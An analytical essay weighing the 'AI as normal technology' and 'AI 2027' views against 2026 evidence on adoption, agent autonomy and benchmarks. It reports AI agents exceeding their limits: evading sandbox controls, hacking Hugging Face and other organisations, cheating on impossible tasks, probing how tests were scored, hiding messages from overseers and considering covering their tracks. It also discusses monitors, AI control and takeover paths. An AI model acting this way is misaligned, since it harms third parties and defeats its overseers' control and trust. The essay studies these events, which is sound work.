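Alexander thinks doctors' use of AI has mostly bypassed institutions. The first survey suggests the opposite for workers in general. Bick and colleagues report in a footnote that 27% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Of these, 82.9% used it, compared with 7.1% of other workers. About four in five people who used AI for work therefore had their employer's encouragement. But some employers may have started encouraging it only after seeing staff use it, so the figures don't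 prove that permission came first.

Firms report less AI adoption than workers do. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 5.4% of firms reported using AI in February 2024, when probably at least one in five workers did. On a later version of the question, the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). Growth of four percentage points in eight months is steady, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to report using AI.

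### Revenue and profit

The best adoption figures for the transformative-AI view are those for revenue. Alexander suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people may be what they will pay for it. In a 2026 exchange on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that the leading laboratories' revenue had overtaken the forecast in *AI 2027*, in which the leading company reached $55 billion in annualised revenue by 2026. Lifland argued that anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI should carry little weight compared with revenue.

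Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so it is well above what a fast-growing company has actually earned. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and the figure in reports from only six weeks earlier was just over $40 billion. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) had a single source for its figure, which was for the end of July. No auditor has confirmed either number. But even if both are much too high, they are far above the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI's finance chief gave for 2025.

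Replying to Lifland, Newman put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. He thought this was very high for such a young technology, but much lower than it should be if the models were as capable as their test scores imply. He took the shortfall as a sign that businesses have trouble fitting AI into their work and that the tests miss some of the models' weaknesses.

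The profits of companies that buy AI have so far changed much less than the revenue of those that sell it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Firms often spend on a technology for years before it raises profits, as factory owners did with electric motors, so a flat figure isn't a sign of failure. But it does mean that rising revenue at the laboratories can't be taken as evidence of rising benefits to their customers.

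### More code, but how much more software?

The two measures should be closest together in programming, because software companies adopted AI early and their staff know how to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they completed.

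The company reached that level in the tenth month. Its active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more.

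The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, the gain was 42% in the researchers' basic model but only about 14% and 18% under two stricter methods, and neither of those lower results was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit developers' spending on AI.

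The extra pull requests were substantive. They were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. But the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

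Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of bottleneck. They write in their guide that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the ones holding it back. But at this company, AI also took over much of the reviewing within months, and the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. This is a small example of what believers in fast diffusion predict, that AI will do the later stages too. It is harder to say whether the reviews were good enough, because He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the new code will be to maintain.

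The age of the code also mattered. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. The company could build new projects around AI from the start, but most of the world's large organisations run on old software.

He and colleagues did not measure the value of the added code. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang come closer to doing so, in work that MIT Sloan (2026) describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise in line with releases.

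The company's spending also shows why revenue is a doubtful measure of diffusion. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so the tool's cost per pull request rose roughly twelvefold. Some of the added spending replaced what the company had paid for Cursor, a rival tool it was phasing out. Even so, an AI laboratory's sales to such a customer could grow many times over while the customer's output less than doubled.

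### Young workers

If AI were already replacing workers, employment should fall first in the jobs where AI can do the most. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they do not claim that AI is replacing workers in general.

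AI may not have caused the gap. Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, which can differ greatly from what people use it for, as the medical secretaries show. The exposed jobs may also have suffered for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or firms cutting back after hiring too many programmers during the pandemic. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear link between AI adoption and changes in employment. Productivity did grow faster in the industries that used AI more, but the researchers don't claim that AI was the cause.

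A comparison between industries could easily miss the gap the Stanford economists see, because a firm that hires fewer graduates and keeps more of its experienced staff can have the same number of employees as before. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the finding would fit either view, since electricity and computers also destroyed some jobs early on.

### Which score do the figures favour?

User counts barely help decide between the two scores for diffusion, because both sides accept that deployment is fast and that some institutions will lag. The figures for hours, tasks and profits favour Narayanan and Kapoor's score for the economy as a whole, because they show that most people use AI for a small part of their work and most firms are not yet earning more from it.

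Those figures are less informative about how long this will last, because the survey data cover only about seven quarters, too short a period to distinguish linear from exponential growth. The share of work hours that AI assists rose by 2.2 percentage points in that period. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, AI will assist half of all work hours in about 35 years, which is the sort of timetable that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in eight or nine years.

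*AI 2027* forecast AI revenue better than a slow timetable would have led anyone to expect, and on that narrow point revenue favours the transformative-AI view. Revenue shows that some buyers are adopting AI very fast, but not that they have reorganised their work around it. Evidence from programming suggests that buyers' spending on AI can rise much faster than their output.

These measures capture little of the AI use that matters most in *AI 2027*, which is use inside the leading laboratories. The laboratories employ too few people to move a national average of work hours, and if one of them made its own research twice as fast, the results of a survey of American businesses would barely change. Since the two sides' forecasts diverge mainly once strong AGI arrives, both should have predicted shallow adoption in 2026, and it could continue until then.

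## Is AI a tool under human control or an autonomous agent?

Adoption figures count AI users, so they provide little evidence of what AI systems do when nobody is directing or checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor give AI a low score for autonomy because they assume that people decide how much freedom a system gets, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that rising capability will take that choice away. Both sides had to argue mostly from principle until 2026, when agents at several laboratories got into outside computer systems without permission.

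### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's score depends on a distinction between capability and power, which they explain in a 2025 essay for their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on how people design the environment it works in.

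Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. He then adds that the system would act on the internet, give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these permissions. Someone has to give the system an internet connection, a budget and staff who will follow its instructions, and that person could refuse. The same model could therefore be powerful in one company and nearly powerless in another.

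The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI more power and more power leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they think people must break one of the two links to keep control. They say that those who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about breaking the first link and concentrate on the second. These people hope to make even a very powerful AI safe through alignment, which means training it to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the first link by keeping capable systems from acquiring so much power.

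The distinction between capability and power works well for a capability like proving theorems, which gives a system no access to anything, but less well for capabilities whose purpose is to gain access. An AI that was good enough at hacking or persuasion could turn that capability into power without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor address persuasion by predicting that AI won't get much better at it than trained people are, but hacking has turned out to be harder for them to address.

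### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervision to last

Narayanan and Kapoor rely first on business incentives, since a company has little reason to buy an agent that keeps making expensive mistakes. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had the most cautious safety culture of four large developers, and it leads the others in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Critics accuse Tesla of using customers as testers, and it faces lawsuits whose cost nobody yet knows. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences in success.

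Four companies make a small sample, and cars are a favourable example because a crash happens in public, the injured person can sue, and officials can withdraw the company's permit. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms often escape the consequences of their mistakes. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety until regulation held them responsible for the harm, and the essay contrasts social media with cars. They therefore want the law to hold firms responsible where they would otherwise escape the consequences, through measures such as liability, standards and inspections.

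Narayanan and Kapoor favor methods of control between leaving every safety decision to the AI and having a person approve each step. They think approving each step usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving without scrutiny or the firm loses to a less careful rival. Most of the methods they prefer come from older fields such as safety engineering. Engineers can give a program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. They can also make its actions reversible, monitor it as it works, and have it stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. In an approach called AI control, a simpler and more reliable AI oversees a more capable one. This approach doesn't depend on the more capable AI having good intentions.

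Narayanan and Kapoor say alignment was instrumental in making language models commercially usable, but they doubt that it can prevent misuse. To judge whether a request is harmful, a model would need to know a lot about the user and the situation, and giving it that personal data would create a new security risk. They compare the problem to phishing, where the best defences against fraudulent emails are filters and browser warnings on the victim's side, and nobody tries to build a word processor that refuses to write them.

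### Alexander's objection

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan, particularly while AI is close to human level. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. He also accepts that control might work forever if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Alexander doubts that ordinary security would control a hostile superintelligence, which he argues would violate the assumptions such security depends on. He cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which your adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. A good password will probably protect you from anyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. Ordinary security assumes that some of your own software isn't working against you, that few attackers will spend a government's budget on you in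 particular, and that no hacker will overthrow the legal system that protects you. Intelligence agencies can't assume all this, so they also try to make sure that their own employees aren't working for the enemy, and alignment is the equivalent precaution for AI.

The comparison also supports control, since intelligence agencies screen their employees but still limit what each one can see because screening sometimes fails. In their Asterisk statement, the two camps agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should let current AI run critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons on its own. They disagree about strong AGI, because the *AI 2027* team expects every form of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

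This disagreement is largely about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control because it won't be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are wrong about that limit, they lose their main reason for expecting AI's autonomy to stay low.

### How long agents can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how much an agent can do unaided. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR estimated a horizon of "at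 least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The May figure is therefore a minimum and can't be used to tell whether the trend has sped up or slowed. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. A correction it made in March had lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

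A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the model works unattended. The model may finish much sooner. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the horizon measures capability. A firm that checked a model's work every ten minutes would give it very little autonomy, however long its horizon.

Success half the time is also a low standard for work that matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, so its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/16). It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents don't fail this evenly, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but an agent with a long time horizon might still need frequent checking wherever mistakes are serious.

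Kapoor and Narayanan coauthored a paper on this problem in February 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), it proposes a more holistic way of evaluating agents, in which developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Two equally accurate agents can differ in reliability. For example, suppose two agents each complete 90 out of 100 travel bookings. One fails on every trip with a stopover and on no others, so its owner can send those trips to a person and safely let the agent book the rest alone. The other fails unpredictably, so someone has to check all 100 bookings.

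Both camps expect AI agents to remain unreliable for some time. In the Asterisk statement, they say it wouldn't surprise them much if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. An agent might fail to book the flight and then lie that it had succeeded. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the fixes to take much longer.

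### An operating system for $916

Companies' demonstrations suggest much more autonomy than this, but outsiders often can't check them. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in fees. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, examines what Google published about the project.

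The single prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google didn't disclose how many attempts it took to write. Google said the final run needed no further human guidance, but it didn't define what counted as guidance. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, and Google's staff then added safeguards and started again. Simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, and Google didn't report checking whether the agents had copied any of them. It didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs.

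People therefore seem to have done a good deal of work before the final run. This fits the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's prediction that specifying tasks will become a larger part of people's jobs. On that view, people move to the start of the process and remain in charge of it.

But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues think the demonstration adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can make progress on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Both camps had agreed in the Asterisk statement that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" before strong AGI. Taken at face value, that prediction looks weak after less than a year. A narrower version could still hold, because nobody defined a long period and the evidence covers only certain kinds of tasks.

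### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

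METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days examining limited records at OpenAI. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports their main findings. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board, and about 700 of them took part in the hack. OpenAI had given some of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat.

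80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that by the second day, the agents had run code on dozens of servers and gained administrator access to several clusters. On 12 July most of the agents suddenly stopped, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when agents in a separate test gained administrator access to one of its own clusters and set off an alarm.

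MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the agents broke in to gather information about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running them during these tests.

Other laboratories had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports Anthropic's explanation that the instructions said there was no internet access and set no boundaries, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. But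 the institute adds that the model continued after its reasoning had flagged a problem. Meta also reported that a model had reached outside networks.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during cyber testing. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an experiment in a fully simulated environment that the institute reported in September. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. This is some evidence that models can overstep their tasks more often as they improve, but the experiment compares only two models, and their training might explain the difference.

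### The pauses that followed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026).

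In September OpenAI imposed another, wider pause, which covered other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

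The shelved release is probably the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives. OpenAI had a new model and customers waiting, but it gave up the revenue, at least for a while, because it couldn't control the model well enough. The earlier pause is weaker evidence of correction, since OpenAI resumed training and had to stop again within weeks.

### A failure of containment?

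Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call the incidents primarily a security problem. They say that already known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI failed to use them. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think an extra dollar is more likely to help if developers spend it on control than on alignment.

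Kapoor and Narayanan don't think old security methods are enough, however, because agents will keep improving and developers will be able to control them only if control research improves too. They are "cautiously optimistic" that it can. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

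This concession weakens the argument from business incentives, which relies on customers refusing to buy badly controlled products. The prototype that drove the attack wasn't a product and had no customers. The *AI 2027* scenario likewise places most of the danger inside a laboratory that is testing models the public hasn't seen. Anyone who relies on incentives needs another reason to expect laboratories to be careful with these models.

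The law might provide one. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. It objects to the word "rogue" because it draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to test it. It warns that investigators who adopt such language may give the company a defence. This argument fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of power, since OpenAI's staff chose the task, the reduced safeguards and the lack of monitoring.

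### Or autonomy that nobody granted?

Alexander wrote about the attack in *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in late July, before METR's report. He lists several mitigating factors, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI may have set up its testing environment badly, but he still calls the attack a case of a misaligned AI going rogue. The usual defence is that the AI was only following OpenAI's instruction to solve the problem. Alexander replies that misalignment "was always going to work" this way.

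Alexander takes his explanation from *AI 2027*. Early language models mostly imitated human writing, so a model that imitated a kind person would behave kindly. Companies then trained models to complete long tasks and rewarded them for success. Alexander expects this training to produce systems that pursue success in ways their developers did not intend. He assumed that the agents had been looking for an answer key. METR found instead that they were mainly investigating how OpenAI scored the test, but this hardly affects his argument, because in both cases the agents were trying to get a better result.

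It is harder to say whether the incident amounts to the kind of loss of control that *AI 2027* warns about. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the two main elements it lacked were treating humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. The missing elements are important, and nothing in the published findings shows that agents will acquire them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard warnings about AI wiping out humanity as sincere but wrong in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*,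 published in AI as Normal Technology.

Negligence can't fully explain the incidents, although some security professionals have treated it as the whole cause. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people in the field had worked this way for years. In his view, the change was in the models' capabilities. The two explanations can both be true, because a testing environment that was good enough for last year's model may not contain this year's model, even if nobody has become more careless. The power that people grant an AI is therefore not purely a matter of choice, since it depends partly on whether their precautions have kept up with its capabilities.

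Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour came to light early. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. If dangerous behaviour always appears first in a mild and visible form, institutions will have time to respond. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar case, comparing the attack to an accidental computer worm of 1988 that prompted people to prepare for deliberate ones.

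The record of detection is less reassuring. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents had also started another message board on an obscure German wiki in May, and that outside researchers found it only months later, when it held roughly 18,000 messages. Alexander asks how many similar cases have gone unnoticed. He also describes a test in which Anthropic caught Claude Mythos considering how to cover its tracks, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In another case, though, the same model posted details of its own break-in on public websites. One of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

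About two months after the attack became public, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting such cases, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Regular reports would help outsiders judge whether agents are overstepping more often or companies are noticing it more.

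All these cases involved computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think cyberattacks are unusual in that agents can carry them out without human help. If they are right, high autonomy in hacking needn't mean high autonomy elsewhere. They want society to build separate defences against other specific dangers, such as biological weapons. Alexander expects training for success to have the same effect on any kind of task, which matters more as AI becomes able to do more kinds of tasks.

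## How general is AI, and how far can it exceed trained humans?

Nearly all the incidents of 2026 involved hacking, so their importance depends partly on how many other kinds of work the same systems can do. The two sides score this generality differently, but they disagree more sharply about how far AI can outperform a well-trained person at any one task. Narayanan and Kapoor have made two testable predictions about this, one on forecasting and one on persuasion.

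### The ladder of generality

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder in which each rung reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do something new. For example, a programmer in the 1990s might have filtered spam by writing rules by hand, such as blocking any email that contained a certain phrase. With machine learning, she no longer had to write the rules, but she had to collect thousands of emails and label each one as spam or not. With a large language model, she can describe spam in a sentence instead.

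In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capabilities can be general, but that developers will have to make them useful largely one domain at a time. They therefore don't expect the ladder to end in a system that does everything out of the box. They discuss o3, an OpenAI model of that year that could search the web and use other tools as it reasoned. They thought it did a decent job of comparison shopping, where mistakes do little harm. A more competent version would even be superhuman at chess, since it could download and run a chess program. But they expected such a system to fail badly at many real-world tasks, and it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training.

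The laboratories' behaviour partly fits this view. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the AI as Normal Technology guide that OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticide. OpenAI wouldn't need to send engineers if the model fitted into farming without their help.

Alexander thinks language models are already general and humanlike enough to avoid this problem. In the AI Futures Project reply, he points out that millions of people use them voluntarily, often against company policy, and cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

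Both descriptions can be accurate, because they concern different ways of using the same model. A lawyer who consults a chatbot uses her own legal knowledge to decide what to ask, and she should notice when it invents a case. To make a product that does the work without her, developers would have to build in that judgement. Alexander concedes that AI can't yet fully replace a paralegal. People have easily adopted AI as an adviser, which is good evidence that it is general, but this is a poor guide to how much work remains before it can act alone.

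According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test because an assistant has to act in many domains with its owner's money, without an engineer to set it up in each household. Neither camp seems to have expected such an assistant so soon, given how long they jointly thought AI might struggle to book a flight.

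### Is AGI a fact about a system or about the world?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that, under any definition of AGI, asking whether anyone has built it can't settle AI's score for generality. Some definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't easily observe that, and AI may transform the world long before its workings resemble a person's.

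Other definitions concern effects, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition could be very useful, since such AI would unquestionably matter. But they say it describes the state of the world, so testing a system for it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on patients. They believe society shouldn't and won't, in which case AI couldn't do the job however capable it became. The work that counts as economically valuable also changes, because people move to tasks that nobody has automated yet.

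The medical example proves less than it seems to. A hospital may refuse to let a newly qualified surgeon operate, but we can still ask how well she would do it. Someone could likewise define AGI as a system that would outperform people if it had the same permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that nobody could check in advance whether a system met this definition, because no simulation captures a messy, real workplace well enough. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. This is a problem for anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive, because the date might pass without agreement on whether it had.

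Most definitions avoid these difficulties by relying on a system's behaviour in controlled settings, which in practice means benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers then build systems that score well on benchmarks but may not be useful.

### What a benchmark measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Researchers can't measure reasoning directly, so they choose tasks that they hope depend on it. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes critics' complaint that general-capability benchmarks lack strong evidence of construct validity. According to the paper, a model's score on one test often predicts its score on similar tests of the same task, but we can't learn about the model's broader capabilities from even a large collection of such scores.

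Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is GPT-4's high score on the bar exam. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes their remark that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam is a tolerable test for people because someone who can memorise and apply that much law can usually also interview a client and notice inconsistencies in a story, but a language model may have the first ability without the others.

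*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half had a contested definition of what they were measuring or none at all, and almost half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports the practical result in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong scores often fail to be reliably useful. It uses "proxy displacement" to mean treating an easily measured score as if it were the complicated thing people care about.

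But a test with poor construct validity provides little evidence either way, so if the bar exam has this flaw, GPT-4's score doesn't show whether it would make a good lawyer. Alexander's case for generality also doesn't depend much on exams, since he mostly points to what doctors, lawyers and programmers already do with AI.

### Three hard benchmarks

Several benchmarks that looked very hard in 2025 or early 2026 no longer do. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the strongest models.

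The two scores come from slightly different tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. These corrections are very unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. The benchmark also has better construct validity than a bar exam, because solving hard problems is part of a mathematician's job. It doesn't test whether a model can choose which problems are worth solving, which is also part of the job.

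ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests generality more directly. It puts the player in an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, so memorised knowledge should help little. People can solve every environment. In the spring, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.50% for the best AI model. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%, as the foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

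The scores differ because the foundation ran the model in two harnesses, which are the software that passes a model information and handles its memory and tools. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison because that score came from its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed to manage how much the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark, while the foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI.

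The 37-point gap between two harnesses supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model's usefulness depends heavily on what people build around it. However, it may support Alexander's position more. If OpenAI's memory features work equally well on other tasks, which the benchmark can't show, the company has to build them only once, and adapting AI to each new domain takes less work.

The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, failed in a different way. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs automatic tests on the model's fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Its audit, described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder), found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflated their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems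 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, making the models look worse than they were.

AI's progress on these benchmarks shows that a low score is poor evidence of a lasting limit. When success is easy to check, developers can now raise scores from near zero to near perfect in about a year or less. The scores are much weaker evidence of how well AI can do whole jobs, which also involve clients who don't know what they want and colleagues who disagree about whether the work is finished. Even in programming, where checking is unusually easy, AI has increased the amount of code people write far more than the number of finished versions they release. But some jobs consist largely of work that a computer can check, and parts of AI research may be among them.

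Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors (2026) want researchers to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task, usually once, and the researchers describe what it did. They think benchmarking the longest tasks is effectively impossible, partly because of the cost. Google's operating system was one such evaluation. These evaluations are closer to real work than an exam is, but a single run can show only that an agent can succeed, not how often it will.

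### Irreducible error and the human ceiling

The two views also disagree about how good AI can become at a given task. Alexander rejects the argument that intelligence is too ill-defined for us to speak of superintelligence. He cites a partly joking paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person but weigh less, yet we can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

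Narayanan and Kapoor have a more specific argument for a ceiling on AI performance near the human level, which doesn't depend on definitions. Chance makes some error unavoidable, and they call this irreducible error. They think that in many tasks, unlike chess, trained people make little error beyond this.

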